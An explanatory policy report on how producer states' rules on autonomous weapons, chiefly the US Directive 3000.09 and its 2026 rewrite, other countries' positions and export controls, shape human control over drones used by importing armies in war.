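# How one country's rules on military AI affect other countries at war

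## What is a human in the loop, and how can another country's rule decide it?

States that build weapons that use artificial intelligence also write rules for how engineers design and test them, how soldiers may use them and which foreign governments may buy them. Many of the armies that fight with such weapons import either the whole weapon or the software, camera or guidance unit inside it. Officials and engineers in another country have then already made choices about the weapon, including whether a person has to approve each attack.

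A weapon has a *human in the loop* if a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can approve or stop the attack once the weapon is on its way, the human is *out of the loop*. The "loop" is the series of decisions from noticing a possible target to checking what the strike did.

### The steps of an attack

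Armed forces divide that series of decisions into steps. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses a common military list: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A plainer version shows more clearly where the person takes part: find, identify, select, approve, strike, assess.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and destroys its target by diving into it. Suppose its camera finds a warm shape beside a road, and software identifies the shape as a missile launcher. Selection is the choice of that vehicle, rather than the one parked behind it, as the target. Approval is a person's agreement to the strike. The drone then dives, and somebody looks at pictures of the wreck. Machines can do all of these steps except approval. If no person has to approve, the strike follows directly from selection.

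With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot strike a selected target until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the person can stop the strike, but it goes ahead if they do nothing. With a human out of the loop, the last human decision is the launch. The first two differ little in practice while the radio link works. If the enemy jams it, a drone that needs approval cannot strike, but one with a human on the loop can still attack unless its designers made it break off when the link drops.

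Lundgren and Wood argue that autonomy raises different worries at different steps in the chain. They are much less troubled by a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified than by one that finds the target and hands it to a person to follow. An operator who approves what software has found, identified and ranked may have very little information of their own on which to base the decision.

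### Autonomous, supervised, semi-autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that binds only the American military, defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This is the most widely shared definition. Lundgren and Wood call it the "standard view" and find it among states, the Red Cross and campaigners. Some autonomous weapons are *operator-supervised*, which means they are designed so that a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

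These categories match the language of loops only roughly. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "in the loop" is close to semi-autonomous and "on the loop" to operator-supervised. But the software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the chosen ones, time the shot and steer the final dive. The operator must still choose the target, but that target can be a group. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not. So an operator may pick a formation and let the drones sort out which drone hits which tank, without anyone approving each hit.

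Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

Diplomats have drawn the line in about the same place. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) meets in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus. Under the group's working draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human operator sets the parameters of the target. In a UN transcript of the talks, the chair explains that if the operator names only a category and the system determines which objects in it to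 engage, the system is selecting the targets.

Lundgren and Wood recall that British doctrine in 2017 used "autonomous" only for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent, which allowed the defence ministry to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Britain has since softened that definition, but while it applied, the same drone could be autonomous under the American definition and not under the British one. A buyer who reads "not autonomous" in a sales document should therefore ask whose definition the seller is using.

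### Two different demands

Suppose an operator gets eighty alerts an hour and has a few seconds for each. The operator is a human in the loop, but is mostly pressing a button. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports this worry from a hearing in Washington.

Many states and campaigners want a standard of *meaningful human control*, under which a person must truly decide on the use of force, with enough understanding, time and power to intervene. In November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross was still calling on states to preserve such control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

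Under the American standard, a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply *appropriate levels of human judgment* when they use force. The right level varies with context, and Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats said the phrase was deliberately vague for that reason. Nobody has to approve each attack. An officer who decides where, when and against what kind of object to release a weapon has exercised judgment, and in some settings that may be enough. The same analysis reasonably finds "meaningful human control", the campaigners' standard, equally ambiguous, but the two phrases are vague about different things. The American standard concerns the fit between a weapon and a situation, and can be satisfied before launch, while the campaigners' standard concerns what a person could know and do. A weapon with no one in the loop might therefore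 pass the American test, while the operator with eighty alerts would probably fail the campaigners' test despite being in the loop.

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, found no general answer in the law of war to what type and degree of human involvement it requires. Some states and experts read the law as concerned only with effects, so that any mix of people and machines is allowed if the results are lawful. Others think it also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves.

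The Geneva experts tried to find a compromise in their December 2025 draft, which refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to secure it: limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, a means of switching the weapon off in time, and a ban on the system significantly changing its own mission without a human. The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but states still disagreed. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, from a preparatory meeting a week later, Russia's delegate wants each state to decide the forms of control for itself, while Austria's wants humans always in control.

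The final report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that late changes removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC (2026) had tied those last four requirements to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. For a country that imports its weapons, losing "design and development" is probably more serious, because importers have the least say over design. Since no international rule settles how much human involvement a weapon must have, national rules decide it, often those of the country that developed the weapon.

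### What a weapon can do and what its users may let it do

Weapons that select their own targets predate modern AI. According to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017), Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) introduced the Harpy in the early 1990s for use against radar sites and mobile missile launchers. A crew launches it from a vehicle behind the front. It flies to an assigned area, circles, and attacks any hostile radar that comes on nearby, according to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*. IAI advertises that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location, and the company's sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous". The American definition also suggests that the Harpy is autonomous, since any hostile radar in an area is a class of targets and not a specific group.

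According to Boulanin and colleagues, such weapons are unusual because their surroundings, not the user, trigger the final use of force. An enemy radar crew triggers the Harpy's attack by switching on their radar, and the people who launched the drone may not know which radar it will hit or when.

China also bought Harpys, and the version it ordered had a datalink that let an operator on the ground or in an aircraft assign the drone to a particular emitter, Flight International reported. The same drone is semi-autonomous when used this way and autonomous when left to circle and wait. IAI later gave the operator a larger role in the Mini Harpy, which combines radar homing and camera guidance with an operator in the loop, according to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*.

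So autonomy depends on both what the hardware and software can do (capacity) and what the user's superiors allow (permission). Just Security gives an example in which permission is much narrower than capacity. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly fly a whole mission themselves, and the company has marketed them with an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target.

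Permission is the easier of the two to change because it needs no new hardware. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which cites documents seen by Bloomberg.

### Three kinds of rule

A *development rule* is a national rule on how a weapon or its AI is designed, tested and approved. It mostly affects capacity. A *deployment rule* sets permission, meaning when, where and with what human role soldiers may use the weapon. A *transfer rule* covers who may receive a system, its software or its parts, and on what conditions. These often include an *end-use condition*, a promise the recipient makes to the producer state about how, where or by whom the item will be used. One document can contain all three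 kinds of rule, as the American directive does, though it leaves foreign sales to a separate approval process.

A dispute between two governments over an arms transfer can partly determine what weapons a third country's operators have. According to DIMSE's *The Harpy*, an entry in a database of Israeli arms exports, China bought Harpy drones in 1995, and they were due for an upgrade in Israel in 2004. The United States demanded that Israel seize them. Israel answered that the drones contained no American components, so the United States had no claim to them. Israel eventually returned them to China without the upgrade.

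### A drone from A, in B's hands, over C

We can change one rule at a time in a hypothetical case. State A, the producer, makes a loitering munition. State B, the recipient, buys several hundred and is at war with state C, the target state.

The drone searches a box on the map for mobile missile launchers. When its software finds a match, it sends a picture to B's operator, and it cannot dive until she presses "confirm". If the radio link drops, it circles until its battery runs low and then ditches in open ground. A's own army uses the drone in the same way, and B has promised A in the sales contract that a person will approve every strike. On a road in C, a farmer is driving a lorry loaded with irrigation pipe, which looks much like a launcher from above. His safety depends on the operator, who may be tired or rushed but has a chance to notice the pipe. When C's army jams the link, the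 drone cannot attack him.

*A changes its development rule.* It now lets manufacturers build in a mode that attacks without confirmation when the link fails. B's next batch of drones has this mode, which appears as a new setting on the operator's planning screen. If B uses it, the human decision moves to before the launch, and probably up to the operator's commander, who has to judge whether the area marked on the map will contain anything in the next hour that could fool the software. Jamming, which used to protect the farmer by stopping the drone, now cuts off the one person who might have seen the pipe. B's promise to approve every strike still stands, so the setting ought to stay off, but B decides whether it does.

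*A changes its deployment rule instead.* Suppose A's engineers have developed the new mode for A's own forces, A lets its soldiers use it, and the export model keeps the "confirm" lock. Nothing changes immediately for B's operator or the farmer, because the rule covers only A's soldiers. Any effect on them would come later and indirectly. B's instructors might train from A's manuals. The factory might design its next model around what its largest customer, A's army, now wants. B's generals might ask why they should be stricter than the system's makers.

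*A changes its transfer rule.* If A drops the promise from the contract but leaves the drone alone, again nothing changes, because the lock works whether or not B has promised anything. A promise matters only where the machine can do what the promise forbids. If the drones already have the unconfirmed mode, only the promise protected the farmer from it, and once A drops the promise, the decision depends on B's own rules.

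A could also refuse to sell. Whether the farmer ends up safer or in more danger then depends on what B does next. B might go without drones, shell the road with artillery, or buy drones with no lock from a fourth country.

B also has some say in this. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes procurement as the phase in which states specify the human role and carry out legal reviews, in a briefing notice published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. If it had the bargaining power, B could itself have asked for the lock and paid for it. B could also have its technicians try to remove the lock, and the farmer would have no way of knowing.

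## What do the main weapons-producing countries require?

None of the main weapons-producing countries requires a person to approve every attack, as far as their public texts show. Several reject weapons that escape human control, but they largely decide for themselves what counts as control. The United States has the most detailed public rule, and in June 2026 its president ordered it rewritten.

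### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive is an internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the reissue did not change the central standard, appropriate levels of human judgment.

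The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, and Pentagon policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop," although many people believe American policy keeps one there. The Washington think tank CSIS made both points in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* while the 2012 directive was still in force, and the 2023 edition did not change either.

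The Pentagon's update to its 2012 directive limits where an autonomous weapon may attack, as well as for how long. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that searches for targets without such limits. Other requirements were softened. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The new glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, which need not be zero.

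The directive restricts autonomous weapons mainly through its *senior review*. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice. For the first approval, before formal development, these are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design allows for human judgment in the weapon's planned use, that its method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target, that a testing plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

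The second approval comes before soldiers receive the weapon, and the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research official. Before the three officials approve it, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Lawyers must have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the surroundings or the data that could later make the weapon fail.

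A weapon that has passed both stages must repeat them if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the officials approved. Scharre calls this 2023 addition particularly consequential. It probably matters most for weapons that depend on machine learning, since a software update can change what such a weapon recognizes as a target while the airframe stays the same.

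### What escapes the review

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from the senior review. So are autonomous weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles and aircraft. The 2012 rules required people to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it off by hand. The 2023 edition dropped that condition and also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre notes that this new exemption lacks the wording about sudden or massed attacks. The last exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

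The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. It therefore seems not to cover software that draws up a list of targets for ordinary bombs. This is a large gap, because the operator who gets eighty alerts an hour may be using such software.

Suppose an American company builds the loitering munition from the hypothetical case for the US Army. With its "confirm" lock, the drone is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. If the army wants the mode that attacks without confirmation when the radio link fails, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon and the three officials have to review it. They would presumably ask how big the search area is, how long the drone may keep searching after it loses the link, and how often its software mistakes a lorry full of pipe for a missile launcher. They could then approve it, since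 the directive gives them no reason to insist on the lock.

The wording of the first exemption may also leave a loophole. It covers semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are *intended* to function autonomously, so it depends on how the military plans to use the weapon. Read literally, the exemption could cover a drone with software capable of attacking unaided, as long as the military did not intend to use that software. A foreign buyer of the same drone might intend to use it.

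The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text listed three officials who "may request" a waiver, joined by "and". The 2023 text lists four, joined by "or", which Scharre takes to mean that any one of them can request it alone.

A more recent reorganization makes this power more important. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, issued by the Department of War (a second name for the Defense Department since September 2025), stresses speed and puts all unmanned and autonomous programmes under one manager, who reports directly to the deputy secretary. The deputy secretary therefore oversees the effort to field drones quickly and also decides whether a drone may skip its review. AGORA, a database of AI laws, records an enacted provision on notifying Congress of these waivers in its entry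 *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### Has the review restrained anyone?

In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons, it said that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review, Breaking Defense reported. The review may have deterred programmes, or every programme may have fitted an exemption. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) supports the first explanation, reporting that some Pentagon leaders treated the directive as a barrier to autonomous weapons even though it did not prohibit them.

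Scharre's notes suggest a less flattering explanation, that some weapons may have gone unexamined before the 2023 edition of the directive. The old edition did not specify where offices should submit weapons for review, and no step in the normal purchasing process required anyone to check whether a weapon needed review. The 2023 edition added an address for submissions, a flow chart, an advisory working group and a requirement to document each exemption.

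Outsiders cannot check whether this has improved. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. An importing government can read in the published rule what American officials are supposed to ask about a drone, but it may never learn whether they asked it.

Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, argued that the directive could make it easier to develop such weapons. Kahn's evidence gives this argument some support. If programmes were held back because officials misread a vague rule as a ban, a clearer rule would remove that obstacle.

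### "Any lawful use" and NSPM-11

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The instruction concerns contracts and does not repeal Directive 3000.09. But it removes the restrictions that companies had written into their own terms, and Liang reads it as a sign that the department would also reassess its own restraints. One supplier, Anthropic, refused to give up its limits on fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

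"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the law of war does not settle how much human involvement an attack needs. If the contract allows any lawful use, the level of human involvement depends almost entirely on the department's own policy, which the department can change.

The White House ordered the rewrite on 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum covers AI throughout the military and the intelligence agencies, and sets out its policy under four headings. *Adoption* means removing unnecessary barriers and getting the most advanced models to staff without delay. *Adaptation* means using commercial and open-source AI where possible. *Assurance* requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and bars suppliers from being able to switch off a system that troops depend on. *Accountability* mostly concerns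 censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and commanders' duty to prevent them.

The memorandum criticizes America's competitors for using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, but it does not specify what oversight an American weapon needs. It comes closest in its definition of controllability, under which people must be able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A weapon with a human on the loop would meet this definition, and so might one that nobody could stop in flight, if engineers corrected the software after a bad strike.

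NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required the department to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The annual review could matter as much to foreign buyers as any single change of wording, since a weapon may take more than a year to deliver and then stay in service for decades. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on the same timetable, set a 120-day deadline for standard testing methods, and cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its related guidance.

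The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update or what any update says, so the 2023 edition is the latest whose wording outsiders can describe with confidence. Early opinion was divided on where the rewrite would lead. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 edition, told Breaking Defense that NSPM-11 contained more continuity than change and that it makes sense to update policy as technology develops. In the same report, Breaking Defense judged that the safeguards would depend heavily on the new directive's details. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, called the deadline tight.

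Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and whether anyone had had time to analyse the risks. Gallego also warned that an accident, which an enemy might provoke by manipulating a hastily fielded system, could lead foreign governments to restrict or withdraw American access to their bases and airspace. Control over this access is one of the few ways other countries have some influence over an American rule on weapons development.

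Commentators also disagree about what the directive should cover. Just Security calls for updating the directive's definitions and keeping the rest. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the whole chain of software that finds targets and directs force, so that the directive also covers programs that make target lists. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would similarly have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change".

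### The Senate's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own draft of the bill on 10 June 2026. Liang describes it as generally favourable to autonomous weapons, since it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it would write the senior review and the standard of appropriate human judgment into law, so that a defence secretary could not remove them, and it would begin to define that standard. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe for manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

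On paper, the draft is stricter than the directive because it appears to require at least a human on the loop. One of the ethical principles in the directive's 2023 edition calls for the ability to deactivate systems that misbehave, but its definitions still allow an autonomous weapon that no operator supervises, and the three officials may approve one. A drone like the Harpy would have trouble meeting the draft's requirement, depending on how lawyers read "supervision". Neither document requires anyone to approve each attack.

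It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, which makes it doubtful that the office would fulfill this requirement. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion.

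In the summer, Liang described the Senate text's final passage as uncertain, and it had apparently not become law by the end of November. The evidence for this is indirect. The same draft would order the creation of a command for robotics and autonomous systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a Pentagon memo of 30 November about setting up such a command still included plans in case Congress did not legislate. The final bill could still keep, reduce or drop the human-judgment provisions.

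### China and Russia

China's best-known statement is a working paper it gave to the Geneva experts in 2022. The paper divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable types. An unacceptable weapon has five features: it is lethal; no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task; nobody can stop it once it has started; it kills regardless of conditions and targets; and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

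The paper seems to treat a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five features. If so, almost no weapon qualifies, since having an off switch or software that does not change after leaving the factory is enough to exclude it. No army has an obvious use for a weapon that attacks regardless of target, and the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. China can therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons without giving up anything it is likely to want.

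Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Many weapons fall between the acceptable and unacceptable categories. For example, a loitering munition that attacks only radars and cannot receive a stop signal is too discriminating to be unacceptable, but it is not acceptable either because nobody can suspend it. The paper has no rule for such a weapon. It also does not bind Chinese soldiers or factories, and the People's Liberation Army has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, accused Chinese manufacturers of selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Esper spoke for a rival, but even if he was right, the sales would not obviously contradict China's definition.

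In 2023 Russia presented the Geneva experts with its defence ministry's concept document on weapons that use AI. In it, the ministry accepts that people must keep control and remain responsible. But Russia's position in the same talks is that each state decides what form that control takes, so the commitment has little fixed content. An earlier Russian definition describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any involvement of an operator. A loitering munition destroys itself in the attack, so it is arguably ordnance and would then fall outside the definition however autonomous it was.

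Russia may already have gone beyond the ministry's language in practice. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The report comes from Russia's opponent in the war, and a drone with this ability might still fly with an operator watching.

### Israel, Turkey and Ukraine

Israel, Turkey and Ukraine have fielded or exported many armed drones, but none of them has a well-known public directive on autonomy. Israeli diplomats say the existing law of war is sufficient and, much like the Americans, refer to human judgment. Any internal rules the Israeli military has on autonomy are largely secret, so the sales brochure for the "fully autonomous" Harpy doesn't contradict any published Israeli rule.

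Turkish diplomats have said that weapons without meaningful human control would be undesirable. The Turkish company STM has advertised its Kargu attack drone with both autonomous and manual modes. The autonomous mode is compatible with the diplomats' position if a commander's decision to launch counts as meaningful control, but Turkey has not said clearly whether it does.

The Ukrainian government's 2023 plan for regulating AI excluded the defence sector. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, told the Associated Press early that year that fully autonomous attack drones were a logical and inevitable next step. Other Ukrainian officials have said that a person should make the final decision to strike. Their statements describe a preference, or perhaps the current state of the technology. A country under attack from drones and jammers has strong reasons not to make that preference a binding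 rule.

### Britain, Germany and Japan

The British defence ministry's 2022 policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Under the policy, this involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or simply setting the limits within which it operates. In the second case, people may make no further decisions after launch. The ministry would want to keep that option for weapons like Britain's Brimstone missile. In one mode, the crew chooses an area and the missile's radar searches it for vehicles that match a stored signature. JSP 936, a ministry directive from 2024, sets out how staff must manage the risks of military AI. It applies to companies mainly through contracts.

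Germany's commitments have mostly been political. The 2018 coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons that are outside human control, and the 2021 agreement rejected lethal ones that are *fully* outside it. Adding "fully" was a small but important concession, because a weapon that a person launches into a chosen area is not fully outside human control. Both agreements bound only the parties that signed them, and only while they governed together. In Geneva, Germany has joined France and others in proposing to ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law and to regulate the rest.

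Japan has come closest to turning such a statement into an engineering procedure. It told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement. In June 2025 its defence ministry published guidelines for research and development on equipment that uses AI. Officials first classify each project's risk by how much the AI's output affects the use of destructive force. Riskier projects then need a legal and policy review, which is meant to stop fully autonomous lethal weapons, and a technical review. The guidelines regulate development itself, and they apply earlier than the American review because they cover research. As in Britain, though, "human involvement" covers more than approving each shot.

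The EU's AI Act of 2024, the broadest AI law in force in Europe, applies in Germany but does not cover systems that companies market, or that armies use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, this is because national security remains the responsibility of member states and international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose. The Act still covers the civilian use of an image-recognition system that a company sells to both police forces and armies, but not a drone-targeting program made only for military use, even if the same engineers wrote both.

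### The rules side by side

| Country | Main public text | Binding? | Human role required | Public or secret | Covers exports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 (2023), rewrite ordered | Yes, on the Pentagon | Appropriate human judgment; senior approval for many autonomous weapons | Rule public, reviews secret | No, separate process |
| China | Working paper (2022) | No | Control, with ability to suspend, for "acceptable" weapons | Position public, military rules mostly secret | No |
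| Russia | Defence ministry concept | Internal policy | Control in a form the state chooses | Outline public, practice secret | No |
| Israel | Diplomatic statements | No | Human judgment | Mostly secret | No |
| Turkey | Diplomatic statements | No | Meaningful control, undefined | Little published | No |
| Ukraine | Officials' statements | No | Final human decision as a preference | Little published | No |
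| United Kingdom | AI policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, on the ministry | Context-appropriate involvement, which may end at launch | Rules public, individual reviews mostly secret | No |
| Germany | Coalition agreements and Geneva proposals | Politically | Not fully outside human control | Position public | No |
| Japan | Development guidelines (2025) | Yes, on ministry projects | Human involvement | Guidelines public | No |

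"Binding" here refers to the national text on autonomy. China, Russia, Britain, Germany, Japan and Ukraine also have a treaty duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to check whether a new weapon is legal. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not ratified the protocol, but American policy still requires a legal review. Article 36 does not specify what role humans must play in using a weapon, and governments rarely publish the results of their checks.

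The last column is the same for all nine countries. Each licenses arms exports under laws separate from any rules on military AI, usually through different officials, who look mainly at the buyer, the secrecy of the technology and foreign policy. In the United States, for example, one group of officials can ask about human judgment when reviewing a drone, while another decides whether a foreign army may have it and need not ask what the first group learned.

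## How does a producer's rule travel with an exported weapon?

A producer state's rule on human approval does not legally bind a foreign soldier. It affects that soldier only if engineers have built it into the weapon, the buyer has promised to follow it, or the buyer does not want to lose something it will later need from the supplier. Building the rule into the weapon is the strongest of these methods because it does not depend on the buyer's officers keeping a promise during a war.

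### What engineers build in

The operator of a loitering munition knows little about a target beyond what her screen shows. She might see live video with a box around the vehicle the software has matched, or only a map icon labeled "launcher". Designers choose what she sees, how long a request to approve a strike stays on the screen, whether one press can approve several strikes, and what happens if she does not answer.

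US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators. The interface must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report the system's status, and give clear steps for switching functions on and off. A foreign army that buys the same weapon will usually get the same interface, since a second one would cost the manufacturer money. This is probably the most dependable way for an American rule about human judgment to reach a foreign operator. This route can fail if the buyer connects the weapon to its own command system and the new screens do not show the manufacturer's warnings.

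The *target library* is the stored set of radar pulses, vehicle shapes or heat patterns that the weapon compares with what its sensors pick up. A weapon that relies on a library will not attack a type of radar that is missing from it, so whoever can edit the library can change what the weapon will attack. If only the manufacturer can edit it, the buyer has to ask for each new type of target, and the manufacturer may need its government's permission to supply it. If the buyer has the editing tools, the producer state loses this influence at delivery. Buyers have good reason to want the tools, because their enemies keep changing equipment and most generals would rather not tell a foreign company what they plan to attack next. In a weapon that uses machine learning, the equivalent of the library is spread through the numerical weights of a trained model. Adding a target then usually means more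 training, for which the buyer needs data, computing power and skilled staff.

Engineers also have to decide what the weapon does when it loses its radio link. It can ditch, fly home, circle, carry on towards a target the operator has already approved, or start searching for a new one. Only the last option removes the human decision about the target. On some drones the choice may be just a setting in the planning software. A producer state that wants to prevent unapproved attacks should make the manufacturer leave the search mode out of the export version, because a buyer's technicians may find a mode that the manufacturer has only hidden from the menu.

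The directive also calls for appropriate anti-tamper mechanisms, such as encryption that stops outsiders from reading or changing the software, to reduce the risk of "unauthorized parties" interfering with the weapon. That phrase clearly covers an enemy who captures the drone, but it may not cover technicians of the army that bought it. Whether the mechanism also stops the buyer from altering a "confirm" lock depends on who holds the encryption keys.

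Manufacturers often make a separate export variant. Because US transfer rules barred some governments from buying the armed Predator drone, the American company General Atomics developed the Predator XP, a version with no fittings for weapons, to sell to them. The US has since loosened its policy on drone exports. Most export variants exist to protect secrets or to stay within limits on range and payload, and neither purpose is a reason to add human control. If a manufacturer removed a secret encrypted datalink from the export model, the drone might be easier to jam, which would give the buyer a stronger reason to want one that can attack by itself.

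### The licence and the promises attached to it

A foreign government can buy American weapons through the US government or directly from the company, which then applies for an export licence. The State Department has the main say in both cases and consults the Pentagon. Congress receives notice of large sales and can try to block them. The conditions of a sale appear in the agreement between the two governments or in the export licence.

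Under American law, the buyer must promise to get American consent before giving the weapon to anyone else or using it for a purpose not already agreed. The permitted purposes are broad and include self-defence and internal security. These standard promises cover who may hold the weapon and roughly what kind of fighting it is for, but not how it chooses its targets. An army that switched off the "confirm" lock while defending its own territory would not obviously break them.

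Negotiators could add to a sale agreement the buyer's promise that a person will approve every strike, as in the hypothetical sale between states A and B. Governments publish few of these agreements in full, so outsiders cannot tell how often negotiators include such a promise. Buyers would have reason to resist it, because it would give a foreign government a say over their tactics. The seller would also need a way to check that the buyer kept the promise.

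### The sales clause in Directive 3000.09

The American directive covers exports in a single sentence of policy, which requires international sales and transfers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through the existing approval process for "technology security and foreign disclosure". Another directive governs that process, in which officials mainly decide which American secrets and technologies, such as stealth, night vision or encrypted communications, a foreign government may receive. They can refuse a sale, but the sentence does not require them to consider human judgment as well.

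The directive separately makes the under secretary for policy responsible for approving the Pentagon's position on such sales. The same official sits on the senior review of autonomous weapons, so the office could use what it learned there about a drone's weaknesses when considering whether to export it. The directive does not require this, and it does not make a sale conditional on the weapon having passed the senior review or on the buyer adopting the American standard.

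The rest of the directive also concerns American forces. Human Rights Watch notes that it does not even cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. The glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets of *US* military operations. If a foreign army's drone hits the wrong lorry, that is not one of the failures the directive is meant to minimize.

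An American company might also develop a loitering munition with its own money and sell it only abroad. Since the Pentagon would neither develop nor field the weapon, the company could apparently export it without the senior review, although it would still need an export licence.

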